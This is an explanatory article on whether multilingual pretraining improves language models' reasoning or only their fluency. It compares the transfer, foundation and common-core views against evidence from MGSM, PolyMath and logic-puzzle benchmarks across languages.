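# Does multilingual pretraining transfer reasoning, or only the ability to write in a language?

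## What it means for a language model to reason in a language

Multilingual pretraining means training a large language model, a neural network that generates text, on writing in many languages at once. Models trained this way write dozens of languages fluently. They also solve problems in mathematics, science and logic, but often do worse when the problem is in Swahili or Telugu than when it is in English, and worse still when they have to work through it in that language. Researchers disagree about whether the extra languages improve reasoning itself, add only comprehension and fluency, or let the model use, in other languages, a reasoning ability it learned mostly from English. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models that anyone can download, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Larger commercial systems may behave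 differently.

### How a model is made

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't single out reasoning or any particular language, so a Telugu newspaper and an English algebra textbook are processed the same way. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Developers track pretraining with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is also the usual numerical proxy for fluency.

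In supervised fine-tuning, the base model then learns to imitate example answers. For a model meant to reason, the examples include reasoning traces, the intermediate text (or chain of thought) that comes before the final answer. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) describes traces that run to tens of thousands of tokens and contain branching, backtracking and self-checking. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually follows. The model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on the answer and not on the language of the trace, unless the developer adds a term for language.

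The stages of training are less distinct in practice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of pretraining: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion more with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and machine-written material, and then hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code come afterward, and the smaller Qwen3 models learn largely from the outputs of the bigger ones. Because a Qwen3 base model has already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics before fine-tuning, it is hard to attribute its reasoning to the languages it learned.

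### What "multilingual" means in practice

Three families of open models supply much of the evidence on base models.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 29 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119, including dialects |
| Gemma 3, 12-billion-parameter version | 12 trillion | over 140 |

The model families differ in much more than their number of languages. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the number of languages roughly quadrupled, but the amount of text also doubled. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes over a million fine-tuning examples, including instructions machine-translated from high-resource into low-resource languages, so some multilingual training also happens after pretraining. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives token counts that include images as well as text and range from 2 trillion for the smallest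 model to 14 trillion for the largest. Gemma 3's pretraining also uses distillation, in which a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each token.

The number of languages a model supports is a weak description of its multilingual training. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* advertises "pretrained support" for over 140 languages and "out-of-the-box support" for over 35. Presumably the longer list covers languages present in the pretraining text and the shorter one covers languages in which the finished assistant works without further training. The amount of training text can also differ enormously between languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) gives each language's share of the training tokens for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from the same year. English made up 78 percent, German 3.5 percent and Swahili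 0.005 percent, which is more than fifteen thousand English tokens for every Swahili token.

Researchers therefore sort languages by resource level, meaning roughly how much text exists to train on, but they measure it differently. Barua and colleagues use each language's share of mC4, a large collection of web text, to class Chinese, French and Japanese as high-resource, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian as mid-resource, and Marathi, Telugu and Swahili as low-resource. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, count pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and divide languages into four tiers. The top tier starts at 20 million pages and the bottom tier ends at 5,000. In the PaLM experiments, a language is underrepresented if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of the training text. Thai is mid-resource by the mC4 measure, in the upper half of the Common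 Crawl tiers, and underrepresented by PaLM's threshold. Swahili is in the lowest group on all three. Averages over "low-resource languages" from different papers can cover quite different sets of languages.

A token holds different amounts of content in different languages. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports tests on 1,997 parallel translated sentences. Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, used an average of 26.6 tokens per sentence in English, 45.7 in Korean and 170.4 in Tamil. The same argument therefore takes over six times as many tokens in Tamil as in English. If an experimenter stops every trace at 32,000 tokens, the Tamil trace can hold about as much content as 5,000 tokens of English. Some of what looks like weaker reasoning could be the result of traces being cut off before the argument is complete.

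### Four abilities behind "speaks Swahili"

The claim that a model speaks Swahili combines at least four separate abilities. The first is predicting Swahili text, which pretraining trains directly and perplexity measures. The second is understanding a Swahili question, which means working out which quantities it gives, how they relate, and what the solver must find. The third is carrying a long argument through in Swahili, where each step must follow from the earlier ones over thousands of tokens. The fourth is writing the answer in Swahili, which may take only a sentence and which a model can do after working entirely in English.

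A model can write fluently in a language and still misunderstand a question asked in it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, looked at wrong answers that stemmed from a misread question. The traces often contained explicit doubt about what the question meant, but the final answers were confident. To define understanding in practice, Kang and Kim sample four solutions to the original question and four in which the trace begins with a correct English translation of it. If the translation leads to at least two more correct solutions, they treat the question as outside the model's understanding of the language. This definition is practical, but it misses questions that the model misreads and also cannot solve in English. Those questions get no correct solutions either way, so they are counted as understood.

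In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) make a similar but more general distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It includes verb agreement ("the dogs in my bedroom are asleep") and unusual constructions, such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which English allows even though it doesn't allow "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on capacities that aren't specific to any language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of facts and tracking a situation as it unfolds.

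The case for distinguishing language from reasoning rests on evidence from the human brain. The regions that respond when people read or produce sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues warn against a fallacy they call "good at language -> good at thought", and also against inferring from poor reasoning that a model has a poor command of the language. It is easy to make either mistake when a model writes Swahili well but gets a sum wrong.

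Their distinction fits the four abilities only approximately. Predicting text is formal and sustained argument is functional, but understanding a question is partly each, since Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings and how they combine in a sentence as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. A model might parse every clause of a Telugu word problem and still be wrong about who owes what to whom.

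Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had largely mastered formal competence in English, but warned against extending that conclusion to languages with little text or with structures far from English. Models may lack even formal competence in low-resource languages. Their other finding, that functional competence was patchy, described models from before training on long reasoning traces became widespread. The largest Qwen3 model has since scored 85.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. This fits their view that functional skills often need specialised training beyond next-token prediction. Whether a trained network also keeps the two kinds of competence in separate parts, as the brain does, is an open empirical question. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates it by examining the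 internals of models.

### Three ways to set the same problem

Experimenters vary the language of the question and the language of the reasoning trace separately to find out which ability fails. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* illustrates this with a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. He now has 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 balls, whatever language the question or the reasoning is written in.

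| Setting | Question | Reasoning trace | The middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English | English | English | "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis balls" |
| English-pivoted reasoning | German | English | "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis balls" |
| Native reasoning | German | German | "2 Dosen von jeweils 3 Tennisbällen macht 6 Tennisbälle" |

In the English-pivoted version, the model has to translate *Dosen* to "cans" itself, and the remaining work is the same as in the all-English version. The native version requires no translation, but every step has to be both correct and in German. Papers often call English-pivoted reasoning "En-CoT" and native reasoning "Target-CoT" or "L2 reasoning".

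Barua and colleagues, who took the separation of question language from reasoning language from a study of Korean mathematics, *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025), use the settings as a measuring instrument. Write A(q, r) for a model's accuracy when the question is in language q and the trace in language r, with "en" for English and "x" for the other language. The drop from all-English to English-pivoted reasoning measures comprehension:

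A(en, en) − A(x, en)

Only the language of the question has changed, so a loss here indicates trouble understanding it. The drop from English-pivoted to native reasoning measures the ability to reason in the language, and is the native reasoning gap:

A(x, en) − A(x, x)

Here the question stays the same and only the language of the trace changes. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of problems in the all-English setting, 80 percent with English-pivoted reasoning and 50 percent with native reasoning. Of the 40 points it loses relative to English, 10 are due to comprehension and 30 to reasoning in the language. Barua and colleagues give an example of this pattern on a single competition problem. A 70-billion-parameter model solved it when the question was in English and when the question was in Swahili but the trace was in English, but made an error when both were in Swahili.

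The subtraction does not cleanly separate the sources of error. A faulty translation of the test question lowers A(x, en) and looks like a failure of comprehension. The 2022 experiments used professional translators, while Barua and colleagues had a model translate many of their harder problems. The native reasoning gap also combines logical mistakes with failures to produce text properly, such as a trace that repeats one phrase until it hits the token limit. The final answer gets little separate attention. In the English-pivoted setting, Barua and colleagues asked for the solution in English as well, because language-detection software is unreliable on short passages full of mathematical notation.

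### What the language of the trace can and cannot show

The native setting also assumes that the model reasons in the requested language, but often it does not. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, to think in French about competition mathematics, and it thought almost entirely in English. When given Japanese questions and told to think in Japanese, it produced most of its reasoning traces in Chinese. A "French" score from such a run is actually an English-pivoted score. Careful studies therefore report language fidelity, the share of traces in the intended language, alongside accuracy.

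However, high fidelity is easy to get. Qi and colleagues began each trace with a sentence in the user's language saying that the model would think in that language. Because a model continues the text it is given, this raised fidelity from 46 to 98 percent on the competition problems, but accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent. The prefix didn't change the model's parameters, so it added no ability. It only made the model work in languages where it performed worse. A trace in correct Thai is therefore evidence that the model can predict Thai text, but not that it can reason in Thai. Nor does slipping into English show that a model can't reason in Thai, since it may be following patterns in its training data.

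Most open reasoning models write their reasoning in English by default, whatever the language of the question, and most open collections of reasoning traces are in English only. Mofakhami and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, which supports 201 languages, on the multilingual mathematics benchmark PolyMath. When the question was not in English, the model wrote 0.2 percent of its traces in the language of the question, compared with 31 percent on easier school problems. A few developers train against this. The French company Mistral, for example, rewarded its Magistral models for keeping to the user's language.

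When a model reasons in English, users who don't speak English may get a correct answer but have no way to check how the model reached it. Barua and colleagues point out that these users cannot easily audit the steps or find the one that went wrong. The problem is most serious for questions that most need checking, such as medical ones. The answer itself may also be worse, because a nuance or a local term can be lost when the model recasts the question in English, and some cultural knowledge appears more often in text in the local language.

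## Three views of what broader pretraining passes on

A developer who wants a model to reason well for Telugu speakers could pay for more languages in pretraining, for reasoning traces in Telugu, or for better English mathematics and code plus a little Telugu. The right choice depends on what pretraining in many languages contributes. Researchers give three main answers, labelled here the transfer view, the foundation view and the common-core view. Few researchers hold one view and reject the others outright, and some papers support two.

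### The transfer view: more languages make a better reasoner

The transfer view starts from a network's limited capacity: it has a fixed number of parameters with which to predict text in every language it is trained on. Storing "house", "casa" and "Haus" as three unrelated concepts uses more of that capacity than storing one shared concept. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) argue in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that this pressure makes a network merge its representations, the internal patterns of numbers that encode the text. On their account, a model first builds separate representations for each language. When it can no longer rely on memorisation, it drops the language-specific features and keeps a common abstraction. Next-token prediction doesn't directly require this sharing, which is a by-product of compression.

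The next premise is that shared concepts let skills transfer between languages. If a network represents "each can holds three balls" in the same way in German and English, then whatever it learned to do with that representation in English should also work in German. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a shared abstract space in Claude models and suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) distinguishes retrieving facts from reasoning with facts supplied in the question, and finds that only the reasoning transfers easily. It hypothesizes that a model uses shared neurons to reason in different languages but stores knowledge separately for each. If so, a model could follow a deduction in Swahili but fail to recall, in Swahili, a date it had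 read in English.

The last premise is that wider coverage produces more sharing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, count neurons, by which they mean single rows or columns of a parameter matrix. A neuron matters for a language if switching it off noticeably changes the network's output on text in that language. It is shared if it matters for all the languages tested, and exclusive if it matters for a language but isn't shared. Their measure is

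shared neuron ratio = number of shared neurons ÷ average number of exclusive neurons per language

The ratio tends to be higher in models with better multilingual scores, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of abstract thought not tied to any particular language. If they are right, adding languages to pretraining should improve reasoning itself and make it more even across languages. Barua and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, crediting broad coverage with "more balanced reasoning".

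The argument has gaps, since Riemenschneider and Frank trace concepts such as "house" and "earthquake", and sharing a concept of a house is very different from sharing the ability to carry out a twenty-step proof. The compression premise also implies that a larger network should share less between languages, because it has more capacity. The evidence on this conflicts. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which larger models relied more on language-specific representations, which hurt transfer, while Anthropic found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

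It is also unclear how many languages are needed. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding one parallel language to English training data improves transfer, and that which language is added matters much less than adding one at all. But that experiment used fine-tuning, and a gain from adding a second language is weak evidence about the effect of going from 29 languages to 119 in pretraining.

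### The foundation view: pretraining supplies the language, and someone has to teach the reasoning

The foundation view holds that pretraining on a language teaches a model to understand it, but that developers have to teach long reasoning in that language separately, through example traces or rewards. A model trained to predict Telugu newspapers and encyclopedia articles learns grammar, vocabulary and enough about meaning to understand a question. It gets almost no practice at sustaining a long argument in Telugu, because hardly anyone publishes tens of thousands of words of false starts and corrections on the way to solving a problem. Barua and colleagues note that good reasoning traces are rare in languages other than English and Chinese.

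On this view, pretraining in the language is still essential, because reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning in a language if the model sometimes produces it. Jinnai (2026) makes this argument in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, after trying to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in Japanese. Only the version with continued pretraining (further next-token training, here on Japanese text) learned to do it. Jinnai concludes that Japanese pretraining and a reward for Japanese reasoning traces are "jointly necessary". However, the successful version had also gone through different post-training, which could also explain the result.

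The *Qwen3 Technical Report* similarly credits the expansion to 119 languages with better "cross-lingual understanding and generation", and attributes better reasoning to the later pretraining stage with more science and code. This shows what the developers intended each stage to do, which may differ from what it did.

*Isolating the Language Shell* (Kwon, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the perplexity of different sets of training traces before fine-tuning and found that it did not reliably predict accuracy afterward. This casts doubt on one simple version of the foundation view, in which fluency is the foundation and a model learns to reason most easily from the kind of text it already predicts best. Pretraining may well lay a foundation, but perplexity doesn't seem to be a good measure of how much a model can build on it.

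### Why one paper supports both

Barua and colleagues make claims that fit both the transfer view and the foundation view. In their conclusion, they take the transfer view, writing that broad multilingual pretraining "substantially improves both comprehension and reasoning". But when they discuss the pretraining experiment, they call such pretraining a "foundation for understanding non-English inputs" and write that models still need to learn to produce long, structured traces in those languages. They end the paper by calling transfer from English alone "insufficient". Both remarks fit the foundation view.

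The claims are compatible, since one concerns improvement and the other concerns the remaining gap. Barua and colleagues measure "English performance recovered", a model's average accuracy in other languages divided by its accuracy in English. After identical fine-tuning on English traces, the Qwen3 base model recovered about two thirds of its English accuracy with native reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5, which had narrower pretraining, recovered about one third. Those who believe in transfer can say that the share recovered nearly doubled without any native traces in fine-tuning, while those who hold the foundation view can point out that Qwen3 still fell about a third short of its English accuracy.

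Even the near-doubling in native accuracy could come from models getting stuck in repetition less often rather than from better reasoning. Barua and colleagues also warn that the base models differ in pretraining data, architecture and size. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that newer, broader models perform better when they reason natively, but weaker evidence that the added languages improved the reasoning.

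### The common-core view: reasoning belongs to no language

On one view, a network needs to learn how to solve problems like the tennis-ball one only once, because a solution that is correct in English is also correct in German. It learns this where worked solutions are plentiful, which in practice means English text, mathematical notation and code. Its performance then varies by language because it is better at reading problems and writing solutions in some languages than in others. Broader pretraining improves this reading and writing but leaves the shared problem-solving ability much as it was.

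Mofakhami and colleagues, at the research group Cohere Labs, argue for this view from fine-tuning experiments. They describe reasoning capability and reasoning language as "related but separable". In their account, a model learns to solve hard problems from a large supply of English reasoning data, and a small amount of multilingual data teaches it which language to write the trace in. When they added languages to the fine-tuning data, the model reasoned in the user's language more often, even in languages for which it had seen no traces, but its accuracy hardly changed. If reasoning and its language were a single skill, one would expect accuracy to change too.

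Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, place the core in a model's middle layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 36 in the Qwen3 model they used. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on traces in different languages and compared how training changed each layer. The changes were similar across languages in the middle layers but differed at both ends of the stack. They infer a "largely language-agnostic reasoning core", surrounded by layers that handle particular languages.

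Lasbordes and colleagues also think that training in English produces the strongest version of this core. Earlier studies suggest that multilingual models reason through internal representations close to English. Fine-tuning on English traces can build directly on those representations, while French traces match them less closely, so the middle layers may specialise less well. They offer this as an interpretation. It makes "language-agnostic" an imprecise term, since a core that develops best in English is not entirely neutral between languages.

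Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, apply the same idea to the input. They divide the work into understanding the question, reasoning in the model's dominant language and writing the answer in the user's language. They treat understanding as translating the question into English. They attribute most of the gap between languages to failures at this stage, and argue that the gap nearly disappears once the model has understood the question. The models they studied reason mainly in English, so the argument covers the loss from comprehension but not the native reasoning gap. Errors may also arise at the output stage. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* cites a study of factual recall in which errors arose in the final layers, as the network converted a language-neutral concept into words of a specific language.

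An experiment by Kwon and colleagues complicates the common-core view without refuting it. They rewrote correct English solutions in a target language, and again in a mixture that kept the English reasoning but put key terms in the target language, then trained a separate copy of a model on each version. The steps were the same in every version, so if capability and language separated cleanly, the copies should have become equally accurate. In some settings they did not. A defender of the view can reply that each copy also tends to reason in the language of its training traces, so a copy trained on Korean may have learned just as much and then lost accuracy because it had to write in Korean during the test. Kwon and colleagues accept that their accuracy measure includes this effect.

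### Where the transfer and common-core views part

The transfer and common-core views are easy to confuse because both rely on shared representations. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its intermediate layers, whatever their language, and supporters of either view could accept this. Both views also imply that a skill learned from English text should be available in other languages.

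The transfer and common-core views differ on what the other languages contribute. If a developer removed all the non-English text from pretraining and kept the English, mathematics and code, the model would reason worse on the transfer view, because the other languages helped to form the shared abstractions. On the common-core view, it would reason just as well, but fewer people could use it.

Nobody cited here has run that experiment at scale, and the work behind the common-core view is not a substitute for it. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a base model with multilingual pretraining. Mofakhami and colleagues start from Tiny Aya, a small model that supports more than 70 languages. Their results suggest that a little multilingual fine-tuning is very effective after broad pretraining, but don't show what the broad pretraining had already contributed.

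Researchers also disagree about whether the shared space is neutral or English. They often examine it with the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state into the words it most resembles. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports that the space can be read this way in the dominant pretraining language, usually English. Chen and colleagues reject the idea that models think in English, partly because some models now do better in other languages on certain tasks. The logit lens can't easily settle this, since an English word may appear because the network is working in English or because English has the closest word for a concept that isn't specific to any language.

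### What each view predicts

Four tests help to tell the views apart. The predictions below are inferences from each argument, and individual researchers might qualify them.

| Test | Transfer view | Foundation view | Common-core view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broader base model, with identical English fine-tuning | English-pivoted and native accuracy both move closer to English, because reasoning improves | English-pivoted accuracy nearly catches up, but native accuracy stays well behind | Both move closer, because connections improve; the added languages do nothing for accuracy in English |
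| A perfect translation of the question | Helps less as pretraining gets broader | Removes the comprehension loss but leaves the native reasoning gap | Removes nearly all of the gap when the trace is in English |
| Middle layers from an English-trained model, put into a native-reasoning model | Helps, and layers trained in other languages help about as much | Helps little, because the skill is tied to the language that taught it | Helps without changing the language of the trace |
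| A small amount of native fine-tuning | Adds little after broad pretraining, and the gain spreads to other languages | Adds a lot, mostly in the language taught, and more traces keep helping | Changes the language of the trace quickly, with accuracy close to the English-pivoted level |

Changing the base model is the most direct test of pretraining, but it is better at challenging the foundation view than at separating the other two. If native accuracy catches up with English after fine-tuning on English traces alone, the model did not have to be taught native reasoning. A smaller rise fits all three views to some degree. Separating transfer from a common core would require two base models trained on the same English, mathematics and code, with only one also trained on many other languages, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are not such a pair.

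In the translation test, Kang and colleagues place a correct English version of the question at the start of the reasoning trace, and the model continues in English. This is a fair test of whether poor comprehension causes the loss, but it doesn't test the foundation view, which concerns what happens when the model reasons in Telugu. To test that view, the experimenter would have to supply the translation and still require the model to reason in Telugu.

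The transplant requires two copies of one base model, one fine-tuned on English traces and the other on, for example, French traces. The experimenter replaces a block of middle layers in the French copy with the same block from the English copy, without further training. If this improves the French copy, the result would support a common core, but a supporter of the foundation view could answer that the French copy had already learned to reason in French from a great many examples. A harder test would use a recipient that had never been trained on French traces. If the core is language-neutral, a donor trained on German or Chinese traces should work about as well as the English one. Lasbordes and colleagues found that neither improved their French model, which favours a core centred on English.

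Small amounts of native fine-tuning should help on any of the three views, so an improvement alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Better tests are whether accuracy keeps rising as traces are added and whether training in one language helps others. Researchers on the common-core side have used very different amounts of data. Mofakhami and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 translated traces for most languages, while Lasbordes and colleagues used roughly 500,000 examples per language. If connecting a language to the core takes half a million examples, the process looks much like teaching the model to reason in that language.

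### The points in dispute

The most basic dispute is whether broadly pretrained models score better in other languages because of the added languages or because of everything else that changed with them. Researchers also disagree about where accuracy is lost. Kang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to understanding the question, while Barua and colleagues find that long reasoning traces in the user's language are the greater obstacle. Part of this disagreement arises because Kang and colleagues let models reason in English, while Barua and colleagues also required them to reason in the user's language. Evidence from inside the network bears on whether models have a single reasoning mechanism and whether it is language-neutral or English.

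Researchers also disagree about whether the native reasoning gap is a lasting limit or a sign of too little training. Lasbordes and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the gap because they relied on prompting or on small amounts of native data. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) raises the same objection to previous work on reasoning in other languages and tests whether larger-scale reinforcement learning can close the gap. If it can, the foundation view is still right that native reasoning needs to be taught, but this would no longer imply a permanent disadvantage.

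## What science, mathematics and logic tests show across languages

Most studies of reasoning across languages refer to MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a 2022 test. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* describes how professional translators put the test's 250 English word problems, each needing two to eight steps, into ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. The translators had to declare that they would not use machine translation. Every answer is a whole number, so a short program can mark the results.

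Google's PaLM solved 62 percent of the problems in English. When it reasoned in English about problems in other languages, it solved 44 percent in Swahili and 46 percent in Bengali, although each language made up less than 0.01 percent of its training text. When it reasoned in the language of the problem, it averaged 44.9 percent in the four languages with the least training text and 47.9 percent in the six with the most, excluding English. PaLM evidently needed little Swahili text to solve arithmetic problems in Swahili, which is some evidence against the foundation view, at least for problems with so few steps.

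The scores also depended on the prompt, which normally included six solved problems before each question. When all six examples were in English, PaLM solved 25 percent of the Swahili problems with reasoning in English. When the examples came from six different languages, none of them Swahili, it solved 44 percent. Six examples in other languages can't teach a model Swahili, so the English-only prompt must have failed to bring out an ability PaLM already had.

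GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same period, solved 0.4 percent of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in Telugu, but 43 percent after Google Translate had translated them into English. It could do much of the arithmetic but could hardly understand the questions in Telugu, which fits Kang and colleagues' later argument that models lose accuracy mainly because they misunderstand the question.

### When the test is wrong

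By 2025 the best models solved more than 90 percent of MGSM in most languages but did surprisingly badly in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English, 95.2 percent in Swahili and 80.0 percent in French, even though it had presumably been trained on far more French than Swahili. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced much of the problem to the test and how people score it.

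A widely used marking program from the data-science website Kaggle deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point. Some languages use the two marks the other way round. If a model correctly answers "2.000", meaning two thousand, the program records 2. If it writes a price of 18 as "18,00", the program records 1800. The program also marked answers written in Bengali digits as wrong.

Some translations changed the math problems. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60 percent of that. The German version discounts every glass after the first, so four glasses would cost $14 instead of $16. Another German question asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English one asks how many are not. Peter and colleagues retranslated the questions that most strong models got wrong, clarified 22 of the English questions, and reran the models with a better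 marking program. The table shows how far each model's score in one language fell below its English score.

| Model | Language | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | French | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
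| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best and worst of the eleven languages ended up within 2 points of each other, and English was not the best for any of the three models. But the Swahili gaps of gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Gemma barely changed, so bad questions can't explain them. Most of the evidence on pretraining comes from models of this size.

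The correction probably inflates the strong models' scores a little. Retranslating the questions they get wrong removes faulty questions, but it may also remove sound ones that they misread in that language. The new marking program doesn't have this bias, and it alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. A more serious limit is that scores of 98 to 100 percent leave almost no room for a gap, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 may also have worked through the Swahili problems in English.

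The corrections also make the 2022 result a little less surprising. French and Japanese were PaLM's weakest high-resource languages when it reasoned in the language of the question, and correcting the questions raised GPT-5's scores most in those two languages, by 8.0 and 8.8 points. Faulty questions may therefore have lowered the high-resource average and made the gap between it and Swahili and Bengali look smaller than it was.

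### Harder mathematics

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, built a test with more headroom. It has 500 problems in 18 languages, divided equally among four levels that run from school arithmetic to olympiads and research-level questions. The lowest level comes from MGSM, probably with some of its faulty translations. The overall score gives each level twice the weight of the one below:

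score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) ÷ 15

Here a₁ is accuracy on the easiest level and a₄ is accuracy on the hardest. A model that solves 90, 70, 50 and 40 percent of the problems at the four levels, from easiest to hardest, scores 50. The best models in 2025 scored slightly higher, with Qwen3-235B at 54.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.2.

Wang and colleagues report differences of up to 10 points between languages. On the hardest level, one of the strongest models solved 45.6 percent of the problems in Portuguese, 40.0 percent in English and 35.2 percent in Swahili. Each level has only 125 problems, so a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. Using the same problems in every language removes some of that noise, but with 18 languages, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by several points by chance. It seems unlikely that Portuguese is really better than English for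 olympiad problems. Kang and colleagues left the hardest level out of their study because the models they tested solved too few of its problems for a meaningful comparison between languages.

The harder levels also depend less on reading. Ordinary language makes up 97 percent of the text at the lowest level but only about half at the other three, where the rest is formulas that look the same in every language. A model with poor Telugu can get further with an equation than with a word problem about shopping. A small gap on competition problems may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model understands the language.

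PolyMath also shows how much machine translation can distort a test. GPT-4o drafted the translations, and language experts then corrected them. The experts found content errors in 20 percent of the Swahili drafts at each of the two hardest levels, compared with less than 2 percent of the French ones. If the drafts had gone into the test uncorrected, these errors alone would have made models appear to reason much worse in Swahili. The same risk applies to the machine-translated problems that Barua and colleagues used.

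Most of PolyMath's languages have plenty of text online. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, July 2026) added 18 languages that researchers test less often. They range from Hindi and Polish to Chuvash, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers, and Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the translations. Scores in the new languages were on average 2.15 points lower than in four high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish but 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. Languages with more data and software tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.65).

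These gaps look small, but Hämmerl and colleagues allowed only 2,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, while the original PolyMath experiments allowed about 65,000. Many models ran out of tokens before answering, even in high-resource languages. If a model fails in every language, its scores show no gap, so the limit could hide real differences. It could also exaggerate differences for Amharic, Hindi and Odia, whose text splits into many more tokens. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

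Scores on this test also depended on whether models followed instructions, such as putting the final answer in a box. Asking models to reason in English, or translating the question back into a high-resource language, helped most of them only slightly. These small gains suggest that understanding the question is not the main obstacle, although a 2,000-token limit would hide much of the benefit.

### Puzzles that need no facts

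A logic puzzle can include all the information needed to solve it, whereas a mathematics problem usually requires the solver to remember something, if only a formula. In one popular kind of puzzle, some islanders are knights, whose statements are all true, and the rest are knaves, whose statements are all false. The solver must work out who is which. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

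Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then her remark is true and Oliver is a knave. Both halves of his "if and only if" statement are then false, which makes the statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey must be a knave. Her remark is false, Oliver is a knight, and both halves of his statement are true, which makes the statement true, as a knight's must be.

The solver needs no facts about the world, only the meanings of a few words such as "not" and "if". But the translation has to preserve those words. If it dropped the "not" from Zoey's statement, as the German translation did in the question about the scouts, the correct answer would be that both islanders are knaves.

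In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate puzzles like this one, with two to eight islanders, into Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They gave the puzzles to three models of 14 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and controlled the script of the reasoning trace by blocking every token from other scripts. On the Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did worst when they had to reason in the script of the question. Switching the trace to Latin script raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44 to 115 percent.

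The question stayed the same while the script of the trace changed, so neither translation errors nor missing facts can explain the improvement. A trace confined to Hindi's script cannot contain any Latin letters, and some of the loss may come from forcing the model to write so unnaturally. Even so, these models were much worse at reasoning through an argument in Hindi than in a script they had seen more of.

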